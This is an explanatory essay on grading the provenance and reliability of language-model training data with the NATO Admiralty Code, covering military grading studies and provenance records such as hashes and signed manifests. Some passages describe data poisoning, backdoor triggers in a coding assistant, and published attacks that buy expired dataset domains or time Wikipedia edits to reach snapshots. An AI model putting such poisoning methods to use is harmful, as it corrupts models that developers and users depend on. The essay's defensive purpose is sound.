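# Grading the provenance and reliability of AI training data the way intelligence analysts grade sources

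## How intelligence analysts grade sources, and what would be graded in training data

Intelligence services collect reports from informants, intercepted messages, satellites and newspapers. Some of those reports are wrong, by mistake or because an adversary planted them. Analysts in NATO countries therefore grade each report with a letter and a digit, using a scheme called the Admiralty Code or the NATO System. The letter, from A to F, grades source reliability, or how far the source can be trusted, based mainly on its record. The digit, from 1 to 6, grades information credibility, or how likely the report is to be true, based mainly on whether other evidence supports it.

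AI developers have a similar problem. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from an enormous amount of text. Most of it was written by people the developers don't know, a few of whom may want the model to learn something false or harmful. Grades like the ones intelligence services use might help developers decide how much weight to give each piece of text and which pieces to leave out.

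### The Admiralty Code

*A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (Icard, 2024) gives the detailed wording of STANAG 2511, a 2003 NATO standardisation agreement. The table keeps the labels and condenses their definitions.

| Grade | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | No doubt of authenticity, trustworthiness or competency; a history of complete reliability |
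| B | Usually reliable | Minor doubt on those counts; valid information most of the time |
| C | Fairly reliable | Doubt on those counts, but some valid information in the past |
| D | Not usually reliable | Significant doubt on those counts, but some valid information in the past |
| E | Unreliable | Lacking in authenticity, trustworthiness and competency; a history of invalid information |
| F | Cannot be judged | No basis for evaluating the source |
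| 1 | Confirmed | Independent sources back the item, and it fits everything else the analyst has |
| 2 | Probably true | No independent source backs it, but it fits the other information |
| 3 | Possibly true | No independent source backs it, and it fits only some of the other information |
| 4 | Doubtfully true | Possible, but the analyst has nothing else on the subject |
| 5 | Improbable | No independent source backs it, and other information contradicts it |
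| 6 | Cannot be judged | No basis for evaluating the information |

An informant may be an impostor, may lie, or may not know enough to get the story right, and a reader cannot tell from a letter grade such as C which of these concerned the analyst. The number grade depends almost entirely on what else the analyst has on file. Under this wording, an item on a subject that nobody else has reported on gets a 4, "doubtfully true", even when nothing counts against it, so the first true report of something new starts near the bottom of the scale. The US Army's field manual on human intelligence, FM 2-22.3, reduces this problem by adding a test of whether the item is logical in itself and reserving grade 4 for items that are possible but not logical.

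NATO later changed the label for grade 1, the top of the digit scale. The usual label had been "confirmed by other sources", but NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures*, in the ratification draft of the edition issued in 2016, uses "completely credible". A second analyst can check a claim of confirmation by asking to see the other source, whereas "completely credible" describes how convinced the first analyst was. The older label would also work better for software that assigns the digit, because a program can at least look for a second source. The draft also gives the letter to a "collection capability", which can be a radar or a camera as well as a person. A sensor's letter depends partly on its known accuracy, and for any source the analyst should consider whether it had access to what it reports.

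The name comes from the Admiralty, the ministry that ran the Royal Navy. Ewen Montagu, who worked in British naval intelligence during the Second World War, credited the system to John Godfrey, the wartime director of the Naval Intelligence Division. Montagu gave this account in a 1977 memoir, more than thirty years after the events. NATO members and the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) now use the code.

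STANAG 2511 requires analysts to consider the source's reliability and the information's credibility, which the two characters represent, "independently of each other". NATO's later draft states explicitly that neither rating should influence the other. The ratings can differ because a reliable source can pass on false information and a habitual liar sometimes tells the truth.

The rule also keeps readers from counting a source's record twice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader starts at even odds that a report is true. The source's good record multiplies the odds by 4, and separate corroboration multiplies them by 3, giving odds of 12 to 1, or about 92 per cent. If the analyst had already let the source's record improve the digit, the digit alone would stand for a factor of 12. A reader who then multiplied by 4 for the letter would get 48 to 1, or about 98 per cent.

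The grades for the source and the information can never be fully separate. A source's letter depends on whether its earlier items turned out to be true or false. Confirmation adds little if the confirming source is itself an E, and the definition of grade 1 doesn't address that case. In experiments, officers have mostly failed to keep the two judgements apart at all.

### Grading one report

Suppose a clerk in a port office reports that a freighter unloaded artillery shells at pier 4 on Tuesday night. The analyst first separates what the clerk saw from what the clerk concluded, because STANAG 2511 also requires reports to distinguish fact from interpretation. The clerk saw long wooden crates under armed guard and inferred that they held shells, so the analyst grades the report of the crates.

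Next the analyst opens the clerk's file, which holds twelve earlier reports over two years. Ten proved right, one had the wrong date, and one was never confirmed or refuted. The clerk's window overlooks the pier, so the clerk can see what happens there. The analyst grades the clerk B because the clerk has given valid information most of the time.

The analyst then puts the file away and assesses the report on its own. A satellite image shows the freighter at pier 4 on Tuesday, which fits the story but cannot confirm it because the crates are not visible. Two local news sites mention guarded crates, but the analyst learns from a few phone calls that both got the story from the clerk's brother-in-law, who got it from the clerk, so they add no independent support. NATO's draft warns of a related fault called circular reporting, in which units use one another's intelligence as support before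 anyone has weighed all of it together. The report of the crates is unconfirmed but consistent with what else the analyst knows, so it gets a 2, making the full grade B2.

If a customs officer who has never met the clerk later reports the same crates, the digit improves to 1 and the letter stays at B. If a second image, taken at the hour the clerk named, shows an empty quay, the digit worsens to 5. B5 is a valid grade for a report that is probably wrong but comes from a usually reliable source. Once analysts learn the truth, they record it in the clerk's file, and it may change the letter on the clerk's next report.

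Now let the same story come from a stranger who telephones an embassy once and hangs up. The digit is still 2, but the letter is F. As Icard explains, F covers sources that are new and sources that have never supplied anything relevant, so that the analyst lacks what is needed to make a judgement at all. An E is different: there the analyst has a record to go on, and the record is bad. The letters therefore run in order from A to E, with F standing outside the order, and 6 stands in the same relation to the digits 1 to 5. (The border between 4 and 6 is less clear. An analyst with nothing else on a subject could defend either.)

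If a spreadsheet converts the grades A to F into the numbers 5 to 0, an anonymous caller graded F because their reliability can't be judged ranks below a known fabricator graded E. This mistake would do more damage with training data than in an intelligence office, because hardly any of the people and websites behind the text have a record that anyone has checked. Treating F as the worst grade would exclude most of the web, but treating it as harmless would let an attacker escape a bad record by registering a new domain name.

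### What a language model learns from

A language model learns in stages. In the first and largest, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, and the training program adjusts it to make the right fragment more likely. Most of the text comes from web crawls, in which software follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. Developers add books, research papers and computer code. Afterwards they train the model on much smaller sets of examples that show how it should respond. People write some of these examples. For others, paid annotators compare two answers and mark the better one, or attach some other label. Other models produce a growing share of the examples.

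*Llamarine* (2025), which describes a model for the shipping industry, shows the two kinds of data at small scale. The model's developers continued the pretraining of a language model on maritime textbooks, research papers and Wikipedia articles, then used a separate set of examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers. The model receives both a navigation textbook and a Wikipedia article as strings of text, and a sentence from one influences it in the same way as a sentence from the other unless the developer treats the two sources differently.

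The usual tool for changing that is the training weight, a number that sets how strongly or how often an item influences the model. For each item i the training program computes a loss ℓᵢ, which measures how badly the model predicted that item, and then adjusts the model to reduce the weighted total

L = w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + … + wₙℓₙ.

If wᵢ = 1 for every item, all items count equally. An item with a weight of 2 counts twice as much, and a weight of 0 removes the item, so filtering is weighting with only zeros and ones. Developers can get roughly the same effect as weighting by showing the model some items more often than others.

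Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. For example, an attacker might publish hundreds of pages praising a fraudulent investment fund, hoping that a future model will recommend it. Poisoning is also one way to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. A coding assistant with a backdoor might write sound programs for most users but insert a security hole when a request contains a certain odd phrase. Ordinary testing will probably miss the backdoor because the testers do not know the phrase.

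### Sources, items and corroboration in training data

The parts of the Admiralty Code have rough counterparts in training data, though they differ between crawled text and the smaller sets.

| | Intelligence | Crawled web text | Written, labelled or generated examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | An informant or a sensor | A web domain, or the person who uploaded the text | An annotator, or the model that generated the example |
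| Item | One report | One document | One example or label |
| Basis for the letter | Earlier reports that proved right or wrong | Errors or tampering in earlier pages | Results on examples with known answers |
| Corroboration | A second source that did not copy the first | A page that rests on separate knowledge | A second annotator who has not seen the first one's answer |

Deciding what counts as the source is harder than it looks in the table. A large code-hosting site is a single domain with millions of contributors, some careful and some careless, so one grade for the whole site is a poor guide to any of them. Grading each uploader separately would be fairer, but most have posted too little to have a record, so nearly all of them would be graded F. An attacker who wants a good grade will look for a respected domain that lets strangers post. When the source is a model, a single mistaken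 belief about medicine can recur across a million items generated in a short time. Matching answers from one model therefore don't corroborate each other, just as the clerk's story wasn't corroborated by appearing in two newspapers.

The item to be graded is also harder to define in training data. An intelligence report tends to be short and to concern one event, while a web page may contain forty claims, two of them false. A single digit for the page would hide those two. Grading each claim would be more exact, but a program would first have to find the claims.

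Copying complicates corroboration on the web, since news sites reprint agency stories and other sites paraphrase them. Developers already remove many of these copies for other reasons. *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (2026), on models for military strategy, reports removing duplicate documents and paragraphs with MinHash, a technique that finds near-identical texts by comparing short numerical fingerprints. This would catch a reprint, but because it compares wording, it would miss a thorough paraphrase, which would look like a second, independent report. Telling a paraphrase from an independent report requires provenance, the record of where an item came from and what happened to it on the way.

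Much training data makes no factual claims. A novel is full of false sentences, but they deceive nobody. A sorting routine either works or doesn't. A sample dialogue in which an assistant politely declines a request shows a way of behaving, so the sensible question is whether that behaviour is good. The corpus in *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* includes both factual and non-factual material. Its developers fact-checked it against historical ground truth, which makes sense for accounts of real campaigns, but it also contains transcripts of wargames, whose battles never took place.

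Grade 6 does not quite fit such items, because it means the analyst cannot judge whether a reported fact is true, and a sonnet reports no fact. A grading scheme for training data would need a separate mark for "not applicable" and another measure to replace the digit. For code, the natural measure is whether the program passes its tests. *DataMan* (2025) offers a more general substitute, rating samples of pretraining data from 1 to 5 on 14 measures of quality. Among its samples from the code-hosting site GitHub, text rated 1 for language consistency is garbled markup and nonsense words, while text rated 5 reads as ordinary documentation. Such ratings are useful for filtering out low-quality text, but a well-written falsehood could also get a 5 for language consistency.

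The letter grade, which rates the source's reliability, applies better to training data than the number does. It is reasonable to ask who wrote a piece of code, and whether that person has slipped in anything harmful before, even when the code can't be judged true or false. This matters particularly for poisoning, because training examples can plant a backdoor without containing any false statements.

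### Whether anyone has used the code this way

A brief search of research papers found no scheme that grades training data with the Admiralty Code's letters and digits, but this is only weak evidence that none exists. The notation would not be an obstacle, because software can already store and read the grades as tags. *Admiralty Scale* provides these tags for MISP, a platform where security teams exchange reports of cyberattacks.

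The closest proposal is by Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026), in *ANML*. They give each training sample a weight made of four numbers between 0 and 1:

w = q × v × r × T.

Here q measures how well the sample's effect on the model agrees with that of its nearest neighbours, and T shrinks as the sample ages. The other two, r and v, closely resemble the Admiralty Code. The contributor's reputation is r, with suggested values of 0.70 to 0.90 for an established contributor with a good record and 0.10 to 0.30 for one with a history of poor data. Whether anyone has validated the data itself is recorded by v, which is 0.90 to 0.95 if an independent party has reproduced the data and 0.05 to 0.10 if someone has flagged or retracted it. *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* describes filtering of training data, so Zahn and colleagues go too far when they say that current training pipelines treat all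 samples identically. But such filters are based mainly on the text and much less on who supplied it.

An intelligence analyst would object to some of the details. Zahn and colleagues let v rise to between 0.60 and 0.70 when someone has verified the contributor's institutional affiliation, but affiliation is a fact about the source, so the item's grade partly reflects the source's standing. A newcomer gets a reputation of 0.30 to 0.50, which sensibly ranks an unknown contributor above a bad one, but nobody can then tell a newcomer at 0.30 from a contributor whose past work earned 0.30. Multiplying r by v loses more information. A trusted contributor's discredited sample (r = 0.9, v = 0.1) and a distrusted contributor's well-verified one (r = 0.1, v = 0.9) both come to 0.09 before the other factors are applied, though a developer would want to discard the first and might well keep the second.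 The Admiralty Code would grade these samples differently, for example as A5 and E1.

*ANML* also assumes that every sample comes from an identifiable contributor. That is reasonable for a hospital that licenses its records to a developer, but a page from a web crawl may come with a URL and a date and no author.

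## What happened when people used the grades

In an intelligence service, one person often assigns a grade and another interprets it. An officer who deals with a source might mark a report B2, and an analyst elsewhere, who may know nothing more about the source, then has to decide how much weight to give a B2. Either can make a mistake, and psychologists working for the US Army started testing both tasks in the 1960s. Similarly, if a developer graded training data, an annotator or a program would assign the grades and the training program would use them.

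### Assigning the grades

Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968) studied the grades given to reports during a US Army field exercise. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) summarises their findings. Fewer than half of the reports had grades. Of those that did, 74 per cent were B2, and B2 and A1 together made up 80 per cent. In 87 per cent of the grades, the letter and the digit had the same rank, as in A1, B2 or C3.

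The code allows 36 combinations, but the people in the exercise gave three quarters of the reports the same one, so the grades were little help in sorting them. A reader with time for only the best third could not have identified those reports by grade.

This doesn't prove that the grades were wrong, since most of the sources in the exercise may have been usually reliable and most of what they reported probably true. Baker and Mace had a better check in a later experiment with officers on an intelligence course, because the school had an approved grade for each report. The officers' letters differed from the school's about 15 per cent of the time, and their digits about 49 per cent. Officers who used a flow diagram, a sequence of simple questions leading to a grade, gave no better ratings.

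The failure of the flow diagram suggests that clearer instructions may not be enough to fix grading. The officers may have followed the steps easily but lacked the information they needed to answer them, such as whether two reports came from separate sources. A program would follow the steps perfectly but would need the same information.

Officers may also have had a social reason to choose B2 so often. Irwin and Mandel (2019), in *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production*, suggest that B2 is the safest grade for the officer who has to defend it, because it presents the report as valuable and the source as trustworthy without sounding overconfident. An officer who marks a report A1 looks gullible if it turns out to be false, and one who marks it D4 may have to explain why it is worth reading.

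Officers also have trouble rating the letter and the digit separately. Miron, Patten and Halpin asked 21 trained and 34 untrained Army intelligence personnel to rate 40 reports on 50 scales, including the Army's scales for source reliability and information credibility (which the Army called "accuracy"). According to the Army Research Institute's *Abstracts of ARI Research Publications, FY 1978* (1980), the participants did not distinguish between those two scales. Their ratings reflected three underlying judgements, which the researchers tentatively labelled accuracy, relevance and directness.

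Halpin, Moses and Johnson then gave the same 50 scales to two groups of 28 captains. One group read messages from the Battle of the Bulge and the other read messages from an invented war. In both groups, the two dominant judgements were about the message rather than its source: whether it was true, and whether it was relevant, important or threatening.

The letter seems to influence the digit more than the reverse. *The effect of source reliability and information credibility* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025) cites the experiment by Miron, Patten and Halpin as evidence that people use a source's reliability to judge the credibility of its information, and not the other way round. An officer who trusts a source and has nothing else on the subject will naturally think the report is probably true. Samet considers this reasonable, since the source's record is then the best guide available.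 But the 2 in a B2 may only repeat the B, and a reader cannot distinguish it from a 2 that is based on separate evidence.

### Interpreting the grades

The readers in Samet's own experiment were 37 Army captains near the end of a course for intelligence officers, 21 of whom had used the scales before. They did the main tasks twice, two weeks apart. Samet excluded another twelve officers because some of their answers were incoherent, so the results describe people who took the tasks seriously and understood them.

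In one task, the captains saw a report graded with only a letter or only a digit and estimated the chance that the reported event would happen. Their estimates for B ("usually reliable") averaged 73 per cent but ranged from 55 to 90. Estimates for both "fairly reliable" and "possibly true" ranged from 40 to 80 per cent.

A gap of that size can change what a reader ought to conclude. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that an enemy unit has moved, and then a source graded B reports that it has. Let r be the probability that the source is right, and assume that it is the same whether or not the unit has moved. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the unit has moved is now

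0.2r / (0.2r + 0.8(1 − r)).

An analyst who takes "usually reliable" to mean that the source is right 55 per cent of the time gets 0.11/0.47, or about 0.23. One who takes it to mean 90 per cent gets 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69. The first has learned hardly anything from the report, while the second now thinks the unit has probably moved. A second, independent report from an equally good source would take the first analyst to 0.27 and the second to 0.95. They would disagree about the enemy because they read the word "usually" differently.

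Samet also asked for the probability that a report was true under each of the 25 combinations from A1 to E5. The table gives the average answers in per cent.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 96 | 92 | 87 | 81 | 75 |
| **2** | 86 | 81 | 74 | 64 | 56 |
| **3** | 74 | 67 | 60 | 48 | 40 |
| **4** | 55 | 48 | 42 | 32 | 24 |
| **5** | 38 | 31 | 25 | 19 | 14 |

The captains' answers depended much more on the digit than on the letter. Changing the digit from 1 to 5 lowered their estimates by 61 points on average, while changing the letter from A to E lowered them by 28. They gave a confirmed report from an unreliable source (E1) 75 per cent, about twice what they gave an improbable report from a completely reliable source (A5). They disagreed more about E1 than about any other grade.

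They showed the same preference when they had to choose between reports. Samet told them that an enemy would attack one of two camps and gave them two reports, each naming a different camp. In each pair, one report had the better letter and the other had the better digit. The captains followed the report with the better digit 72 per cent of the time in the first session and 78 per cent in the second. Only one of the 37 mostly followed the report with the better letter in both sessions.

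Readers therefore rely most on the digit, the part of the grade that graders are least likely to get right. If Baker and Mace's officers are typical, about half the digits differ from what an instructor would have given.

Most of the captains expected the two characters to match. Samet asked them to imagine that a computer fault had wiped out one character of the grade, and to estimate how likely each possible value was. Ten of the 37 treated the missing character as independent of the surviving one, which is how the field manual describes the scales. The other 27 thought that a C most likely went with a 3, a B with a 2, and so on. The grades in the 1968 exercise had roughly followed this pattern. When Samet asked directly, 24 of the 37 said they could not truly make the two judgements independently.

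The captains were fairly consistent when they repeated a task after two weeks, but less consistent from one task to another. For example, an officer who thinks an A3 report about one camp is a better guide than a C1 report about the other should also give A3 the higher probability when asked for numbers. According to Kelly and colleagues' summary of Samet's results, officers instead gave the two grades equal probabilities or reversed the order in a third of cases. The vast majority of participants contradicted themselves at least some of the time.

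### Do conflicting grades make judgements less stable?

A5 and E1 look like the hardest grades to interpret, because the letter and the digit conflict. Mandel and colleagues reported evidence for this in 2023. When they asked small groups of intelligence analysts to judge the same grades twice, the analysts' two answers seemed to agree less for conflicting grades than for matching ones such as A1 and E5.

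Kelly, Mandel and colleagues tested this again with 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States. Every participant saw A1, A5, E1 and E5, along with two grades in between, such as A3 and C1. They rated, from 0 to 100, how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with each grade would be and how likely they would be to use it. They gave each rating twice, except for trustworthiness.

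The new experiments pointed to a flaw in how the 2023 study measured stability. Its scoring rule tended to give smaller errors when a person's two answers were near an end of the scale. People put A1 near the top and E5 near the bottom, so matching grades would have looked stable even if people were no surer about them.

Kelly and colleagues replaced it with a rule that leans the other way. If the two answers are p₁ and p₂, and they differ, the error is

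|p₁ − p₂| / min(max(p₁, p₂), 100 − min(p₁, p₂)).

A change from 50 to 60 gives an error of 10/50, or 0.20, while a change from 85 to 95 gives 10/15, or 0.67. A ten-point change counts as a larger error near the end of the scale because there is less room left to move.

The 2023 pattern disappeared under the new rule. Among the analysts, errors were smallest for grades that conflicted moderately, such as A3, and largest for grades that matched. Among the public, errors were also smallest for moderate conflict, though only the difference from strong conflict was statistically significant. When Kelly and colleagues applied the rule to the 2023 data, the average error was 0.20 for moderate conflict, 0.23 for strong conflict and 0.30 for matching grades.

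The new rule penalises answers near the ends of the scale, just as the old one favoured them, so the result does not show that matching grades confuse people. A fairer test compares the conflicting grades A5 and E1 with C3, a matching grade that people also tend to put near the middle. Only the 2023 data included C3. Its average error was 0.16, against 0.21 for A5 and 0.24 for E1, but only the difference from E1 was statistically significant. Conflicting grades may well be harder to judge consistently, but Kelly and colleagues rightly call the evidence inconclusive.

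The experiments also complicate Samet's finding that the digit dominates, because how much the letter counted depended on the question. The analysts rated E1 slightly above A5 when Kelly and colleagues asked how accurate the information was likely to be, but rated A5 above E1 when asked how trustworthy it was. Their ratings of informativeness and likelihood of use did not differ significantly between the two grades. Samet's captains had a concrete story about an attack to consider, while Kelly and colleagues showed people only the grades, which may explain part of the disagreement.

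The analysts and the public weighed the letter and the digit in much the same way, although 62 per cent of the analysts had seen the scales before, compared with 13 per cent of the public. Kelly and colleagues point out that an experienced analyst is not necessarily an expert in the code, so a group that used it every day might do better.

### Faults in the design

Of Samet's 37 captains, 31 blamed these problems on the officers who used the scales rather than on the scales themselves. Irwin and Mandel disagree. They argue that methods such as the Admiralty Code "mask rather than effectively guide subjectivity", so that a personal judgement looks like a measurement. Four features of the design support their view.

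The most obvious problem is the lack of numbers. The officer who grades a source B and the analyst who reads the grade both take it to mean "usually", but the definition allows one to mean 55 per cent and the other 90. More training would not remove this disagreement unless the trainers taught a number.

The code also gives each source a single letter, whatever the subject. Suppose, with invented figures, that the port clerk from the earlier example is right about ships 95 per cent of the time but about local politics only half the time. If four fifths of the clerk's reports are about ships, the overall record is 86 per cent, which looks like a B. A reader who applies that B to the clerk's next political rumour is relying on a report with only an even chance of being right. A single grade would be misleading in the same way for a website with excellent articles on chemistry and careless ones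 on nutrition.

B2 is clearly better than C3, but the code has no rule for deciding between B3 and C2. The 25 grades from A1 to E5 form 300 pairs, and in 100 of them one grade has the better letter and the other the better digit. (Samet used those 100 pairs for the question about the two camps.) On average the captains gave C2 a 74 per cent chance of being true and B3 only 67 per cent. That order was their own habit, and an office that sorted its reports by letter first would put B3 above C2 without breaking any rule.

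Finally, a grade can depend on the order in which reports arrive. Suppose one source says that a bridge is intact and another, equally good, says that it has collapsed. The first report to arrive has nothing contradicting it and may get a 2 if it fits the general picture. The second contradicts the first and may get a 5. If they had arrived in the opposite order, the grades could have been reversed. An analyst can fix this by regrading the first report, but has to remember to do so.

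### The defence of the code, and proposed repairs

Samet's report also contains the strongest evidence in favour of the code. The captains disagreed about the probability each grade stood for, but they largely agreed on the order of the grades. Samet ranked the 25 grades by each captain's probabilities and compared every captain's ranking with every other's. The average correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Meeland and Rhyne had found similar agreement in 1967 between collectors, analysts and users of intelligence. An agreed order may be enough for an analyst deciding which of two reports to read first, or for a developer who wants to discard the worst tenth of a dataset, but a developer who wants to set training weights needs numbers.

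The experiments also have limits. Most of the Army's participants were students on courses, and a bare code on a form is a poor substitute for a report about a place the analyst has studied for years. More importantly, none of the experiments compared people who had grades with people who had none. They show that the code conveys judgements badly, but an office without a code would still have to convey them, probably in phrases such as "a good source", which have no numbers attached either.

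Samet proposed replacing both characters with a single number for the probability that the report is true. The office would still record each source's reliability, separately for each subject if possible, and use that record to work out the number. Analysts could check such numbers against events, since about 70 per cent of the reports they marked 70 per cent should turn out to be true. They cannot check "probably true" in that way. But Samet expected "formidable problems" in getting people to produce numbers that pass this test. A reader who sees only the final number also cannot tell an improbable claim by an excellent source from a plausible one by an unknown source. Of the captains, 21 favoured a single scale and 16 opposed it.

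Samet also disliked the grades F and 6 because they let an analyst avoid a difficult evaluation. That complaint is fair when an officer has a file on the source and hasn't read it, but less convincing when there is no file. Without an F, the officer would then have to guess, and the reader would think the grade was based on the source's record.

Irwin and Mandel also want numerical probabilities, but their larger proposal is to stop using one scale for every purpose. They would give analysts guidelines that vary with the context and have them work more closely with the people who collect the information. Instead of rating a source in general, an analyst might ask whether it could have seen a particular event or had a reason to lie about it. These questions directly address the problem of the clerk who knows ships and guesses about politics. But they take longer to answer, and the failure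 of Baker and Mace's flow diagram shows that a list of questions does not guarantee better answers.

Icard proposes a grid of nine categories, in which the source is honest, imprecise or dishonest and the content is true, indeterminate or false. Each combination has its own description, so readers don't have to work out for themselves how to interpret a bad report from a good source. Unlike the letters A to E, the grid also separates careless sources from lying ones, which is a more useful distinction for anyone worried about poisoned data. It loses some detail, however, because sources that are right 60 per cent and 95 per cent of the time could both count as honest. Kelly and colleagues suggest testing the grid against the Admiralty Code.

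British police forces have simplified their own version. The older form, 5x5x5, had five grades for the source, five for the information and five codes for who could receive the report. The newer form, 3x5x2, has only three grades for the source: reliable, untested and not reliable. Most of its five grades for the information now record how the source came to know it, for example directly or at second hand. An officer can often find that out by asking, which is easier than deciding whether something is "possibly" or "probably" true. The shorter source scale also leaves fewer borderline cases. Samet wanted a finer scale, citing research in which nine categories conveyed more information than five. A finer scale is better if the people using it can tell the categories apart, but the Army's experiments give little reason to think they can when the categories are only words.

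### Which faults would survive automation

Some of these faults come from people, and a program could avoid them. A program has no reputation to protect by choosing B2. If it scores grades with a fixed formula, it will always rank A3 and C1 in the same order. Someone also has to replace the word "usually" with a number, which then applies to every document. If that number is wrong, it will be wrong for the whole dataset, whereas the thirty-seven captains made different mistakes, which partly cancel out in an average.

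A language model that grades documents from written definitions, by contrast, would work with the same vague words as the captains, and it might have learned similar habits from its training text. Developers would have to test it much as Samet and Kelly and colleagues tested people, by giving it the same items twice, changing the wording of the question, and checking whether most of its grades are B2.

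Any program that copied this design would have the same faults. A single reliability score for each website would hide the difference between its chemistry and its nutrition pages, just as a single letter hides the clerk's weakness in politics. A grader that can see a page's web address while judging its content may let the source influence the digit. A developer can guard against this by removing the address and anything else that identifies the source before the content is graded, which an intelligence office often cannot do. A program that grades pages one at a time as they arrive will favour whichever side of a contradiction it processed first. Grading them together would avoid that but require comparing far more text.

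Because there is no rule for ranking B3 against C2, somebody would have to decide how to treat them in training. An analyst can consider the two reports without ranking them, but a training program needs a weight for each. Whoever writes the formula for those weights will decide all 100 disputed comparisons at once, perhaps without realizing they were in dispute.

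## Recording where training data came from

A developer can't grade a source without knowing who the source is. In an intelligence service, the officer who dealt with an informant usually knows who they are, even if later readers see only a code name. A training document may pass through several organisations before it reaches a model, and any of them can lose the author's name or change the text.

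### From the author to the training run

Suppose a pharmacist writes a page about safe doses of a painkiller for a local clinic's website. A web crawler saves the page. A publisher strips menus and advertisements from the crawl, discards near-copies and releases the rest as a dataset. An AI developer downloads the dataset, filters it again and trains a model on it. To grade the page properly, the developer would need a record from every step.

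| Step | What to record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Author | A name or a lasting pseudonym, the date, and how the author knows the facts | Nobody can build up a record of the author's earlier work |
| Host | Who controls the domain, who may post there, and when the page changed | A stranger's post benefits from the clinic's good name |
| Crawler | The full address, the time, and a hash of the saved page (a short code that changes if the page does) | Nobody can tell which version of the page the crawler saved |
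| Dataset publisher | Which crawl the page came from, every change to the text, and where any removed copies were | A cleaning error looks like the author's mistake |
| Training run | The version of the dataset, the filters and training weights, and how often the model saw the page | Nobody can tell whether the page influenced the model |

Removing duplicates can be particularly damaging to the record. If thirty advice sites have copied the pharmacist's page, the publisher's software keeps one copy, which may well come from an advice site. In that case, the pharmacist's words reach the model attributed to that site. The publisher could avoid this by keeping the addresses of the copies it removes. Developers could also use that list to avoid counting the thirty sites as corroboration.

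These records are much easier to keep at the time than to reconstruct later. *Large Language Model Sourcing*, a survey by Pang, Gu and colleagues (2025), compares marking data in advance with inferring afterwards which training data influenced a model's output. Inferring the source afterwards works on models that already exist, but it yields only probabilities.

### Primary sources and relays

Intelligence analysts distinguish a primary source, who has direct access to the information, from the people who relay it. In the earlier example of the port, the clerk who saw the crates was the primary source, and the brother-in-law and the two news sites were relays. The pharmacist is a primary source for what happens at the clinic's counter. But if the pharmacist copied the doses from a national drug handbook, the handbook is a better candidate for the primary source, and the pharmacist is a relay.

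Relays need their own grades because they fail in different ways. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pharmacist gets a dose right 95 per cent of the time. The clinic's web editor, the crawler and the dataset publisher each pass it on unchanged 99 per cent of the time, and any change makes it wrong. The chance that the model sees the right dose is

0.95 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.92.

If the publisher's faulty cleaning software preserves the dose only 80 per cent of the time, the result falls to about 0.74. A developer who sees only the errors might blame the pharmacist and give a good source a low letter grade.

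US Intelligence Community Directive 206 requires analysts to cite the sources behind their finished reports and to describe what affects the quality of those sources, such as their access, motives, possible bias and expertise, and the age of the information. A 2024 standard, ICS 206-01, covers citations of public, commercially available and open-source information. Written descriptions of source quality avoid one fault of the Admiralty Code, whose letters combine honesty and competence in a single grade. Writing them by hand for billions of web pages would take far too much work, but a developer could do it for the few hundred domains that supply the most text.

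### Changed content at a trusted address

A citation that gives only a web address is a weak record, because the owner of the address can change what is there. Many image datasets contain only addresses and captions, often because the images take up too much space or the publisher has no right to distribute them. Each user downloads the images separately, sometimes years after the publisher looked at them.

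Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed that attackers could exploit this gap. Some of the domains listed in the datasets had expired, so anyone could buy them and put different images at the old addresses. At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two popular image datasets. That is about 41,000 images in LAION-400M.

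Replacing even such a small share of a dataset can be enough to change how a model behaves. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025 per cent of the dataset, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on the result. In 60 per cent of their attempts, the model misclassified a chosen picture as they intended.

New datasets were also vulnerable to the attack. On the day COYO-700M was released, 0.1 per cent of its images were on expired domains that together cost less than $1,000 to buy. The publisher had taken nearly a year to collect the dataset, and some of the domains had lapsed during that time.

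To find out whether people still downloaded the older datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought several of the expired domains and returned error messages instead of images. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that anyone had already carried out the attack, and found none.

Their second attack concerned Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo malicious edits within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots, which Wikipedia took on a predictable schedule. An attacker who edited an article just before the snapshot reached it could get the edit into the permanent copy, even if a volunteer soon removed the edit from the live site.

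In both cases an attacker exploits a good reputation. Wikipedia's reputation rests on articles that volunteers have had time to correct, but a snapshot can include text they haven't seen yet. An expired domain's record reflects what its previous owner published. A developer who grades domains should therefore record which owner and period each letter grade covers, and reset the grade to F when the domain gets a new owner.

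### Hashes, signatures and manifests

A cryptographic hash function converts a file of any length into a short code that can reveal whether the file has changed. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters. If someone changes the pharmacist's "500 mg" to "5000 mg", the code will be completely different, and there is no known practical way to construct a second file with the same code. If the crawler records the code H(d) for the page d, a developer who later receives a page d′ can compute H(d′) and check whether it matches H(d).

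This works only if the developer can trust the recorded code, since an attacker who can replace a file may be able to replace the code stored beside it. The publisher therefore adds a digital signature, which it computes from the record with a secret key. Only the holder of the secret key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. A certificate from a recognised authority links the public key to a named organisation.

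In 2021, Stokes, England and Kane applied these tools to machine learning in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*. Their system at Microsoft, VAMP, gives each dataset, program and model a signed manifest, a small file that describes it. The main fields are an identifier, the location of a master copy, the type of file, a copyright notice, one or more hashes, and links to the manifests of whatever the object came from. For a large dataset, VAMP can store a separate hash for each chunk, so that a training program can check each one as it reads the data.

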